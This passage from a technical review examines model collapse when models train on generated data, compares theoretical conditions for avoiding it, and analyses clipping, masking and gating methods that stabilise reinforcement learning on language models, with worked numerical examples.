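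Loss on test stories rose from one generation to the next with replacement, for every model size and sampling temperature, but stayed the same or fell with accumulation. Accumulation also gave later models more data, so the researchers ran a control in which the generated dataset grew equally fast but contained no original stories. Models trained on that dataset still got worse, though more slowly than with replacement.

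GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in this experiment, using a kindergarten vocabulary. Small models can learn such text well, and it has fewer rare cases to lose than a corpus of human writing would. Accumulation worked less well for a model that generated faces. The model's test error kept rising slowly. Its faces still varied in major features such as gender, but it no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses.

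A simple calculation explains why keeping old data helps. Gerstgrasser and colleagues extended earlier work on linear regression, in which each model fits a line to noisy labels produced by the previous one. If c is the error of the first model, the error after n generations is

c × n with replacement, and c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) with accumulation.

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Under accumulation, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the data, so its noise moves the model by 1/n as much and adds 1/n² as much squared error. If the data is all replaced but the dataset grows by one batch per generation, the terms are roughly 1/n instead, and their sum has no limit:

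| Generations | Replacement | Replacement with a growing dataset | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

The figures are multiples of c. In this setting the models generate only labels for real inputs, so it resembles pseudo-labelling more than writing new text. Accumulation also requires the thousandth model to train on 1,000 times as much data as the first, which the table doesn't show.

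### Eight meanings of collapse

Whether the accumulation column shows collapse depends on the definition. The error rises by 64%, but it never grows without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, annotated 28 papers and found eight definitions in use:

- a catastrophic rise in the average loss on real data;
- any rise in that loss compared with training on real data alone;
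- a rise without limit over the generations;
- a fall in variance towards zero;
- a change in how fast performance improves with more data;
- the loss or blending of whole categories in the data;
- the loss of rare cases;
- the appearance of invented data that the original distribution would not produce.

Researchers can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same graph. In one experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same result as evidence that accumulation prevents collapse, because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar problem in the OPT-125M experiment. By their reading of an earlier version of the paper, perplexity settled 12.5% to 50% above its starting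 value. Perplexity therefore did not rise without limit, but the strange new text meets the last definition of collapse.

Even in a single toy problem, the estimated variance can shrink towards zero in almost every run while its average squared error grows without limit. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, considered repeated estimates of a Gaussian's variance, each from n samples of the previous Gaussian. After T generations, the average squared error over all possible runs is (1 + 2/n)^T − 1 times the square of the true variance. With 100 samples per generation, a typical run has lost more than 99.99% of its variance after 1,000 generations, but the average squared error is about 400 million times the square of the true variance. A few runs in which the variance becomes enormous dominate that average.

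Newer papers still use different standards. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as a much larger error than the same amount of natural data would give. In *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) say a model has forgotten something if training on its own output changes its predictions on average, since that output contains nothing the model did not already know. They call this explanation of degradation tautological. The explanation does not show how large the change is, or whether it affects anything people care about.

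Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most alarming predictions rely on unrealistic conditions, above all the deletion of all earlier data, but that the loss of rare cases is a real threat. Schaeffer was also a lead researcher on the accumulation study, so the two papers are not independent support for that view. The distinction is still useful here because a bounded average loss guarantees little about the rare methods in the opening example, each of which barely affects the average.

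### How much real data is enough?

Several theoretical results give conditions for avoiding collapse. They appear to conflict on how much real data a training set needs because they rest on different assumptions about whether new real data arrives and what happens to the old.

Kanabar and Gastpar (2025), in *Model non-collapse*, studied the case in which fresh real data keeps arriving but nobody knows which samples are real. The task is to estimate the probabilities of a fixed list of outcomes, such as the methods in the opening example. After a first batch of real data, each new sample is real with probability α and otherwise comes from the previous estimate. All batches stay in the training set. They derived the best accuracy any estimator could guarantee, even one that knows α, and compared it with the accuracy possible if every sample were labeled with its source.

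If α never falls below some fixed level, the two accuracies differ by at most a constant factor, and the estimates keep improving. As α falls towards zero, labels matter more. Up to constant factors, a batch of n samples provides as much information as nα real samples if the batch is labelled, but only nα² if it isn't. For example, a batch of a million samples that is 1% real contains 10,000 real samples, but without labels it may provide only as much information as about 100.

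The square comes from separating the two sources. If 1% of a batch is real, a method's frequency among the real samples has a weight of only 1% in its frequency in the batch. To recover the real frequency, an estimator subtracts the expected contribution of the generated samples and multiplies the remainder by 100. This also multiplies the random error by 100 and its variance by 10,000, so a million samples are only as informative as 100 samples with the original variance.

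A "constant factor" can therefore be large. With a steady real share of 1%, this guarantee may require 100 times as many samples as one with labels. That factor eventually stops growing, but it keeps growing if the real share shrinks toward zero. For example, if the real share in generation t is 1/√t and batches are equal in size, the corresponding factor is about 3 after 100 generations and 18 after 10,000.

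Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about training that adds no new real data. They studied maximum likelihood, the usual basis for training language models, which chooses the parameters that make the training data most probable. Training starts with n real samples, and each generation adds n synthetic samples to all the earlier data, so after 100 generations only 1% of the data is real. With high probability, the error in the parameters is still at most of the order of 1/√n, about the same as for a model trained on the n real samples alone.

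The number of samples per generation must increase with the planned number of generations T, but only in proportion to powers of log T. For a model with 1,000 parameters and a 5% allowance for failure, planning for 1,000 generations instead of 10 requires about ten times as many samples per generation.

The proof mainly assumes that all the candidate distributions have the same support, that their log-probabilities change smoothly with the parameters, and that the data contain some information about every direction in which the parameters can change. Barzilai and Shamir argue that neural networks mostly satisfy these conditions, at least approximately. The third assumption is doubtful for large networks, which often have many parameter settings that produce nearly the same output.

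Accumulation can fail without these assumptions. Barzilai and Shamir constructed families of distributions for which maximum likelihood works well on real data but collapses on accumulated data. In one family, the first model is excellent, but the second has a substantial chance of being bad at any sample size, even though half of its training data is real. These examples show that keeping the original data is not always enough, but they are artificial and do not show that language models behave this way.

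Xu and colleagues asked whether training can remain stable with no real data after the first generation. In their simplest example, each generation estimates the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1. If the first estimate uses n real samples and later ones use n₁, n₂ and so on from the previous model, the expected squared error is

1/n + 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …

With n samples in every generation, the error after T generations is T/n. If the sample size starts at n and doubles each generation, the total error never exceeds 2/n. The total also stays bounded if the sample size at generation t grows as t^1.1, or as any other power of t greater than 1. Estimators with a substantial bias need even faster growth, because their errors tend to add up in one direction instead of partly cancelling.

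The doubling schedule requires more than 1,000 times the original number of samples by the tenth generation. The extra samples help preserve what the first model learned, but they cannot reveal a method that was missing from the real data. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025), a master's thesis, supports the same conditions in two simple settings. In almost every individual run, collapse occurs unless the amount of data grows fast enough or the old data stays in the training set.

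The quality of the first model also matters. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, considered models that retrain each time on a fixed set of real data plus output from the latest model. Their condition for stability can be written as

λ(1 + κε) < 1/2,

where λ increases with the amount of generated data relative to real data, ε is the distance between the first model's distribution and the real one, and κ depends on the shape of the model's likelihood. Even with a perfect first model, λ has to be below 1/2. If κε is 1, the limit falls to 1/4, and if κε is 4, it falls to 1/10.

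Stability here means that small errors die out and the model returns to what it would have learned from real data alone. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so training on more generated data than it allows may not cause collapse. It also applies only when the model is already close to what it would have learned from real data, and a developer would struggle to measure κ and ε for a large language model.

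The table compares the settings:

| Result | Real data | Generated data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues (theory) | First generation only | Latest output, fixed amount | Variety disappears |
| Xu and colleagues | First generation only | Latest output, fast-growing amount | Error stays bounded |
| Barzilai and Shamir | First batch, kept | All output kept | Error stays bounded under the assumptions |
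| Bertrand and colleagues | Fixed set, reused | Latest output, limited amount | Returns to the solution for real data |
| Kanabar and Gastpar | Fresh samples in every batch | All output kept | Improves with a constant real share, more slowly with a shrinking one |

The results are compatible. With accumulation or fast-growing samples, the error added in each generation shrinks fast enough for the total to stay finite. Reusing enough of the real data corrects part of the old error every time. Only this last setting provides new information about the real distribution, which is what allows the estimates to keep getting closer to it.

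All of these guarantees depend on models that make mostly random errors or start close to the truth. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) examines generators of the kind used for images, trained with fresh real data every round, and identifies four sources of error in their training and sampling. One of these alone is enough to make the model drift progressively away from the real data. A constant share of real data can limit such a bias without removing it.

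### The recommended shares of generated data

Based on this literature, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) recommends at most 10% generated data for safety-critical reasoning, such as medical, legal or financial tasks; 30% to 50% for models that follow instructions; and 60% to 90% for low-risk generation of images or text, provided that variety remains healthy.

The reviewers cite no experiment for these numbers. A table elsewhere in the review lists four papers as the basis for that part of its advice. The review describes two as being about image generators and two as being about the statistics of text generation, including the finding that the safe share of generated data depends on the task. It doesn't describe any of them as comparing medical, legal or financial tasks at different shares of generated data. The figures seem to reflect the reviewers' judgement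 that riskier uses deserve more caution.

Other evidence fits the recommendations only loosely. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the distribution stayed stable throughout with 90% fresh data. This matches the strictest limit, but it comes from a diffusion model, and stability at 10% generated data does not show that 20% would be dangerous. The upper range of 60% to 90% is outside the region where Bertrand and colleagues guarantee stability, although accumulation can work in theory at 99%.

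Xie and Hu also advise keeping some human data at all times, "even if small". But *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that adding small, fixed proportions of real data is not enough, and argues that more is needed than earlier work implied. The good result with 10% real data in the OPT-125M experiment is not strong evidence against this, because it came from one small model over a few generations.

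A percentage also leaves out how many real samples there are. If 10% of a 1,000-sample set is generated, the other 900 samples are real, and there is a 41% chance that none of them shows a method people use in one of every 1,000 solutions. If 90% of a million-sample set is generated, 100,000 samples are real, and about 100 of them would be expected to use the method. The larger set has far more information about rare cases, even though it meets only the loosest limit and the smaller set meets the strictest.

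The percentage also doesn't show whether anyone has checked the generated data. All the solutions in Singh and colleagues' self-training recipe were model-written, which exceeds every recommended limit, yet training on them improved the model. The problems came from people and the answers had passed a check, but the theorems above don't cover either condition.

### What a filter on single samples can do

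A filter that rejects text above a set perplexity under a frozen model could catch the strange text in Shumailov and colleagues' later generations, but it could also reject the rare methods in the opening example. Random sampling has a 37% chance of losing each of these methods in the first generation, while a filter that rejects every use of a method always loses it.

No filter can restore a method that has disappeared, because a share of zero stays zero however strongly selection favours the method. Checking solutions one at a time would not reveal the loss, as in the earlier example of a model that solved every problem by algebra.

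Counting how many of the rare methods appear in a batch would reveal the loss. A batch of 1,000 solutions from the corpus would contain about 63 of the 100 rare methods, while a batch from the tenth-generation model would contain only about 15, a difference far larger than chance would produce. The absence of one particular rare method from 1,000 samples is weak evidence of drift, because it happens 37% of the time without any drift. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 samples.

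This count requires a list of the methods, and no such list exists for ordinary text. Myakala and colleagues note that the studies they reviewed describe how collapse develops but give no procedure for deciding whether an unlabelled corpus has a problem. They measure vocabulary variety instead, but this could miss the loss of a proof technique that uses common words.

A score for single samples is most useful when it gives information about their source. In Kanabar and Gastpar's setting, a perfect detector of generated text would make the million-sample batch as useful as 10,000 real samples, rather than about 100. They write that the loss of accuracy as the real share shrinks toward zero is unavoidable without further knowledge of the true distribution, such as human feedback or labels that are sometimes wrong. A detector like the one Drayson and colleagues used could provide such labels.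 It would have to be very accurate at a real share of 1%, because if it kept 95% of the human samples and 5% of the generated ones, only 16% of what it kept would be human.

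## What limits does reinforcement learning on language models use?

In a single reinforcement learning run, the model generates answers and trains on them, repeating this cycle hundreds or thousands of times. The usual limits are based on how far the current model has moved from the slightly older version that wrote the answers, not from a trusted corpus.

### How a model's own answers become off-policy

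Answers that were on-policy when the model wrote them become off-policy as training changes the model. Some of this is hard to avoid because switching between generating and training takes time, so developers usually generate a large batch of answers and divide it among several updates. Staleness is the number of updates that each round of generation supplies. A value of 1 means every update uses fresh answers. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) gives 4 as a typical value.

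Some systems also use several versions of the model to generate a single answer. *BAPO* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes "partial rollouts", which pause a long answer at a token limit and let a later version continue it.

The software can make an answer slightly off-policy even without a delay. Developers often generate text with one program, such as vLLM, and train with another, such as FSDP. Small numerical differences between the two can give the same token different probabilities even when the model's weights are identical.

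### What clipping does to one token

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, has the model answer each question several times. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in answers with a negative one. If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

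The importance ratio here compares a token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the answer. If the token had probability 0.10 then and has 0.15 now, the ratio is 1.5. The usual band runs from 0.8 to 1.2, and clipping replaces 1.5 with 1.2. GRPO then maximises the smaller of two values:

ratio × advantage, or clipped ratio × advantage.

In a good answer with an advantage of 1, the values are 1.5 and 1.2. The smaller is 1.2, which stays the same if the model changes slightly, so the gradient is zero and the token has no effect on the update. In a bad answer with an advantage of −1, the values are −1.5 and −1.2. The smaller is −1.5, so training still lowers the token's probability.

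| Probability | Ratio | In a good answer | In a bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 → 0.15 | 1.5 | No update | Training lowers it |
| 0.10 → 0.11 | 1.1 | Training raises it | Training lowers it |
| 0.10 → 0.05 | 0.5 | Training raises it | No update |

Clipping therefore prevents training from pushing a token's probability further in a direction it has already moved too far, but allows training to push it back.

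The band restricts improbable tokens most. A token with probability 0.001 reaches the upper limit of 1.2 when its probability rises to 0.0012, while a token at 0.9 can never reach it, because its probability would have to be 1.08. The band also does not measure quality. A nonsensical answer that the model has just written has a ratio of 1 for every token, so it falls within the band.

### Clipping, masking and whole-answer ratios

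Unlike clipping, masking also blocks updates that would bring a token back towards its old probability. Masking can apply to chosen tokens or to a whole answer.

Both methods can use ratios for single tokens or for whole answers. A whole-answer ratio is the product of the answer's token ratios, so it can become extreme even when every token is inside the band, as in the earlier example of 100 tokens that each became 10% more probable. A few answers could then dominate an update, so methods that use whole-answer ratios, such as GSPO, have to clip or normalise those ratios.

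GRPO avoids multiplying the token ratios together by weighting each token by its own ratio, but this is an approximation. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound on its error that grows in proportion to e^D − 1, where D is the sum of the absolute logarithms of the token ratios. If every ratio is 1.01, e^D − 1 is 1.7 for 100 tokens and about 21,000 for 1,000.

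Their own method is meant to convert off-policy tokens into on-policy ones. Suppose three possible tokens had probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 when the model wrote the answer, and now have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The ratios of new to old probability are 1.2, 1 and 0.5. The method accepts each token with a probability equal to its ratio divided by the largest ratio, which gives 1, 0.83 and 0.42. Accepted tokens then occur in the proportions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, as if the current model had written them, so the method gives them a weight of 1. Rejected tokens keep their ordinary ratios.

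Li and colleagues' claim that this introduces no bias is true of the accepted tokens alone, but not of the accepted and rejected tokens together. In the example, the third token should have a total weight of 0.1, but its accepted copies contribute 0.083 and its rejected copies 0.058, for a total of 0.142. Ordinary ratios would give exactly 0.1. The method gives steadier weights but loses some accuracy, which may be a good trade. Li and colleagues report consistent gains on mathematics and search tasks for Qwen3 models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, with about 1% more training time.

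### Answers up to 1,024 updates old

Tian and colleagues tested how stale answers can become before GRPO stops working. Each of their main runs lasted 4,096 updates. Standard GRPO generated new answers every 4 updates, while the stale version did so every 1,024, or four times in total. The model trained on each answer only once.

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, was trained with the usual band, clipping removed a growing share of the tokens and accuracy levelled off early. Widening the band to between 0 and 5 restored the rapid early learning, so the stale answers still contained useful information. But the model collapsed partway through training.

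A lower limit of 0 means that training can keep lowering the probability of a token in a bad answer indefinitely. In the runs that collapsed, the average ratio of these tokens fell sharply. Tian and colleagues defined a trigger as a token in a bad answer with a ratio below 10⁻⁴, and compared several masks:

- Masking only the triggers did not prevent the collapse.
- Masking the other tokens after the first trigger did prevent it, even though the triggers stayed in the update.
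- Masking everything after the first trigger, or the whole answer, also worked.

The triggers do little direct damage because the ratio multiplies the gradient, so a tiny ratio means a tiny update. The tokens after them can do more. Suppose one token's probability has fallen from 0.2 to 0.00001, and the next token has probability 0.5 under both versions of the model. The next token's own ratio is 1, so training penalises it at full strength, even though the current model would almost never reach that point in the text. Tian and colleagues call such text off-support, although the model still gives it a tiny probability.

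This explanation fits the results, but masking the later tokens also removes many more penalties than masking the triggers alone. Masking the same number of randomly chosen tokens in bad answers would help show whether position matters.

The resulting method, Mu-GRPO, combines the 0-to-5 band with a rule that masks any bad answer containing a trigger. M2PO is an earlier method that masks tokens when the ratios in a batch vary too much. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems, with staleness in brackets.

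| Model | GRPO (4) | GRPO (1,024) | M2PO (1,024) | Mu-GRPO (1,024) | Hours, GRPO (4) → Mu-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.6% | 18.3% | 21.4% | 22.9% | 22.7 → 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3% | 41.8% | 46.8% | 48.0% | 23.7 → 18.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.5% | 25.5% | 28.1% | 29.7% | 20.5 → 12.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.3% | 41.2% | 50.1% | 48.2% | 58.2 → 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1% | 60.2% | 67.8% | 68.6% | 61.9 → 51.3 |

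Mu-GRPO's main benefit is speed. It was more accurate than standard GRPO on four of the five models, but by less than one point on three of them, and it was 2.1 points worse on Qwen3-8B. The scores come from each run's best checkpoint on these same problems, which inflates every method's results and can hide a decline in accuracy late in training. In a separate test on programming problems, Mu-GRPO scored 38.6% after 45.7 hours of training and GRPO scored 39.3% after 98.9 hours.

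The exact cut-offs mattered less than having some limit at each end. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trigger levels of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ gave 48.0% and 47.6% accuracy, but a level of 0.1 removed too many answers and gave 45.2%. Upper limits of 3, 5 and 10 gave between 47.3% and 48.0%, while removing the upper limit reduced accuracy to 43.6%. Accuracy fell to 45.7% when the model generated all its answers at the start instead of generating fresh ones during training.

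### Staleness and lost variety

Xi and colleagues found that training a 7-billion-parameter model on staler answers made its entropy fall faster. A model with very low entropy is nearly certain of each next token, so it rarely tries alternatives. Staler answers also made training less stable, and it sometimes collapsed, while training on fresh answers remained stable.

Entropy falls when training rewards a probable token or penalises an improbable one, and rises when it rewards an improbable token or penalises a probable one. Tokens with ratios far from 1 tend to be improbable, so the usual upper limit on the ratio mostly blocks rewards for improbable tokens, which would help preserve variety. Bad answers also supplied most of the tokens, partly because the model wrote longer answers to hard questions.

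Raising the upper limit improved performance and counteracted the fall in entropy. Relaxing the lower limit worsened performance and made entropy fall faster, which fits the collapse that Tian and colleagues saw with a lower limit of 0.

DAPO, another variant of GRPO, raises the upper limit to a fixed 1.28. BAPO, which Xi and colleagues propose, resets both limits for each update. The lower limit starts at 0.6 and the upper at 1.2, and BAPO raises them in small steps, to at most 0.9 and 3.0, until good answers contribute at least 40% of the training signal. This target controls the balance between rewards and penalties, not how far the model moves.

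A 32-billion-parameter model scored 87.1% with BAPO on the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, and 80.0% on the 2025 edition, compared with 84.6% and 78.8% with GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 70.8% and 62.5% with BAPO, compared with 69.2% and 59.2% with GRPO. Each edition has only 30 problems, so each gain is about one problem or less.

### A ratio that does not change during training

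GRPO's ratio moves away from 1 as the model changes. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization*, use one that doesn't depend on the current model. They trained diffusion language models, which start with masked text and can fill in the positions in any order. Their method, DMPO, defines a target distribution in which each answer's probability is proportional to

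original probability × e^(reward/α),

where a smaller α favours high rewards more strongly. An answer's weight is its target probability divided by its probability under the version that wrote it.

Suppose an answer had probability 0.01 when the model wrote it and has a target probability of 0.03, so its DMPO weight is 3. If training raises its current probability to 0.02, GRPO's ratio for the answer goes from 1 to 2, but the DMPO weight is still 3. Training remained largely stable with 24 updates on the same batch of answers.

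A constant weight does not by itself stop the model from moving too far. Basic DMPO has a natural stopping point because its loss is lowest when the model matches the target. But it made no progress on Sudoku with small batches, because even bad answers had positive weights. Zhu and colleagues fixed this by subtracting a baseline, for example 1, from each weight. An answer with an old probability of 0.03 and a target of 0.01 then has a weight of 0.01/0.03 − 1 ≈ −0.67. Training indefinitely on the same batch would push this answer's probability towards zero instead of 0.01, so DMPO still needs fresh answers from time to time.

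The 24 updates are not directly comparable with Mu-GRPO's 1,024 either, because DMPO trained repeatedly on the same answers. With the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA model and answers of up to 256 tokens, DMPO solved 80.9% of Countdown puzzles, compared with 67.2% for the best earlier reinforcement learning method. On Sudoku it scored 63.8% against 24.2%, but on two sets of mathematics problems it led by less than one point. These results compare whole methods, so they do not show how much the constant weight contributed.

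### When the most predictable answers cause the collapse

In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown, generating new answers with the current model for every update. The importance ratio was therefore always 1, and clipping never took effect. Performance rose at first and then collapsed. A smaller model trained on mathematics also became much worse late in the run. Adding a weak penalty on KL divergence from the original model, which predicted forgetting in earlier experiments, did not prevent the collapse on Countdown.

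Their alternative is a gate that masks an answer if its log-probability per token under the current model, averaged over the whole answer, is above −0.15. This threshold corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.86, or a perplexity of 1.16. The gate therefore rejects answers that are too predictable, whereas an ordinary perplexity filter rejects text that is too surprising.

With the gate, training on fresh answers remained stable. In ordinary training with four updates per batch, the gated models averaged 26.0% and 34.0% on mathematics tests, compared with 25.5% and 33.0% for GRPO. Further tests on Countdown provide good evidence that the most predictable answers were responsible for the instability:

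- Discarding the same share of answers at random led to collapse within 100 steps.
- Masking predictable good answers but keeping predictable bad ones also led to collapse.
- Letting some of the predictable answers through led to collapse, which came sooner the more of them the gate let through.
- Masking the least predictable answers as well brought no further benefit.

Zhang and colleagues explain the danger with a theorem. Changing a token's probability p by a small amount δ produces a KL divergence of at least about

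δ² / (2p(1 − p)).

For the same change in probability, the divergence is about 13 times as large at p = 0.98 as at p = 0.5. But training normally changes the probability of a nearly certain token less, because the gradient on its logit is much smaller. Zhang and colleagues reply that Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales updates so small gradients can still have large effects. This is plausible, but the theorem does not prove it.

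Penalties on bad answers are another possible explanation for the collapse. Of the tokens that the gate removed, 49% came from answers with zero advantage, which would have taught the model nothing. Another 45% came from bad answers and only 6% from good ones. The gate therefore mostly removed penalties on wrong answers the model was confident about. Those penalties would also have applied to any correct steps in the answers. Mu-GRPO's mask removes penalties too, but from answers that have become very improbable. Masking only the predictable bad answers would test whether penalties alone explain the collapse.

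The collapse with fresh answers seems to conflict with the stable runs that Xi and colleagues report. The experiments used different models and tasks, and the size of the updates may also matter. Dividing by the standard deviation makes some advantages much larger. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 instead of 0.875. A GRPO variant without this division remained stable for 300 steps even with clipping removed, but the collapses with fresh answers happened after more than 300 steps.

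These results are strong evidence against a general rule that samples nearer to the model are safer. Training led to collapse on fresh answers, which are as near to the model as possible by importance ratio, and on highly predictable answers, which are as near as possible by perplexity.

Training on samples close to the model's own output can still protect against other harms. In the earlier study of masking and forgetting, self-generated programming answers had an average perplexity of 1.16, exactly at this gate's limit, yet training on them preserved the model's other abilities. But that study used only correct answers and a fixed dataset. Reinforcement learning also penalises wrong answers, and it repeatedly rewards whatever the latest model produces, which can narrow the model's output much as a self-scoring filter does.

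### Comparing the cut-offs

| Method | Cut-off | What it measures | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.8 to 1.2 | Change in one token's probability since generation | Clips the token |
| DAPO | Upper limit of 1.28 | The same | Clips the token |
| BAPO | Lower limit of 0.6 to 0.9, upper limit of 1.2 to 3.0 | The same, with limits that depend on the balance of good and bad answers | Clips the token |
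| Mu-GRPO, band | 0 to 5 | The same | Clips the token |
| Mu-GRPO, trigger | Below 10⁻⁴ | The same, but only in bad answers | Masks the whole answer |
| M2PO | 0.04 | How much the ratios vary across a batch | Masks tokens |
| Likelihood gate | Above −0.15 | Average log-probability per token under the current model | Masks the whole answer |

A developer cannot use a threshold from one row of the table in another row, or in an ordinary data filter. Mu-GRPO's 10⁻⁴ is a ratio, while the 10⁻³ threshold in the priming experiments is a probability. A token whose probability was 0.0001 when the model wrote it and is still 0.0001 has a ratio of 1, so it passes every ratio limit in the table, though it is well below the priming threshold. A token whose probability has fallen from 0.9 to 0.5 is outside the usual ratio band, although the model would still choose it half the time. An answer that the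 model has just written, with a perplexity of 1.1, passes every ratio limit but fails the likelihood gate.

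## What is lost when drifted samples are excluded, and how can it be kept?

A model learns little from text it already predicts well, because probable tokens have small gradients. It can learn more from an improbable token, but that token may be an error or useful new information, and its probability doesn't show which.

Suppose that ten people all shake hands with one another, and a model has to work out how many handshakes take place. It writes four solutions:

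| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | A: Each person shakes 9 hands and each handshake involves two people, so 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45. | B: Each person shakes 9 hands, so 10 × 9 = 90. |
| Unfamiliar | C: Put the people at the corners of a ten-sided polygon. Each handshake is a side or a diagonal, so 10 + 35 = 45. | D: Put the people at the corners of a ten-sided polygon. Each handshake is a diagonal, so there are 35. |

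Suppose also that A and B have a perplexity of 1.3 under the model, and C and D have a perplexity of 6. A filter that rejects everything above 2 loses the new method in C and keeps the mistake in B. Raising the cut-off to 7 keeps all four. No cut-off can keep C and reject D, because they have the same perplexity.

### Whose writing a quality filter rejects

The developers of GPT-3 used a distance score to choose web pages for training. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this "quality filter" from its published description. The filter is a classifier trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from a random sample of the web. A text's quality score is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the text belongs to the first group.

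They applied the filter to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Scores were higher for larger schools and for schools in urban, wealthier and more educated areas, even when a regression controlled for the other factors. Each effect is small. Doubling local home values, for example, adds about 1 percentage point. But the effects add up, so by the same regression a school would score about 7 points lower than another if its county's population was 50 points more rural, its area had 30 points fewer adults with degrees, and local homes were worth a quarter as much.

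These factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools, and the schools were not a random sample. Subject matter had a much larger effect. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points.

The quality score was a poor guide to other kinds of quality. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in score between articles from factually reliable and unreliable news sites. For essays from an English exam, the score had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks and depended far more on which question the student was answering. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays tended to score lower than fan fiction.

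The study measured which texts score badly but did not train models without them. It cites Gao (2021), who found that aggressive use of this filter made models worse at later tasks.

### Rare words in wrong answers

Reinforcement learning can remove unfamiliar material without any filter. For example, when training penalises solution D, it also lowers the probability of the word "polygon", which the model needs for solution C.

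Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* that GRPO gradually eliminates useful low-probability words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Rewarding high entropy does not solve the problem, because it also makes irrelevant words such as "cost" and "fine" more common. In their experiments, this reward made training collapse sooner.

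Their method, Lp-Reg, protects a token if it meets three conditions:

1. Its probability is among the lowest 1% in the training batch (0.5% for the larger of their two models).
2. It is more than 2% as probable as the most likely token at that position.
3. It appears in an answer with a negative advantage.

The second condition is meant to separate useful words from noise. If the most likely token has probability 0.8, the cut-off is 0.016, so "wait" at 0.03 can qualify for protection but "cost" at 0.002 cannot. Lp-Reg then sets the probability of every token below the cut-off to zero, rescales the rest, and penalises the KL divergence of this distribution from the current model.

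With Lp-Reg, Qwen3-14B averaged 60.2% on five sets of mathematics problems, compared with 57.4% for GRPO and 57.5% for the best alternative. Qwen2.5-32B scored 52.5%, compared with 51.5% for the best alternative. These are each run's best scores, so they overstate how well every method performs. In a longer run, the 32B model trained stably for about 3,000 steps.

Removing the noise cut-off caused a collapse, and protecting tokens at the most uncertain positions, instead of the least probable tokens, did not help. Huang and colleagues also found that, among improbable tokens, exploratory words consistently had a higher average probability than irrelevant ones. However, they compared only a few example words, and the rule does not depend on what the words mean.

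The published formula gives little protection, however. If the tokens below the cut-off have a total probability of 0.02, rescaling raises the probability of "wait" from 0.03 to 0.0306, so the KL term pushes its logit up by only 0.0006. In the earlier GRPO example, a wrong answer had an advantage of −0.58, which would push the same logit down by 0.56. The experiments are evidence that the method works, but the explanation for why is less certain.

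Lp-Reg is unlikely to let in many harmful answers, because it only reduces some penalties. Rewards still depend on the verifier, so the method can't work without one.

### Can reinforcement learning leave the base model's support?

Researchers debate whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, only makes a model's existing solutions more common. If so, self-training cannot recover a method that the original model lacked.

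Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original 32-billion-parameter model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

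Both results can hold at once. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and training raises the solve rate to 60% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Average accuracy rises from 2% to 30%, but pass@256 falls from 99% to 50%.

With so many attempts, the model could guess some answers correctly by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had produced at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest grade-school problems it solved. The same pattern appeared on programming problems, where passing every test by chance is very unlikely.

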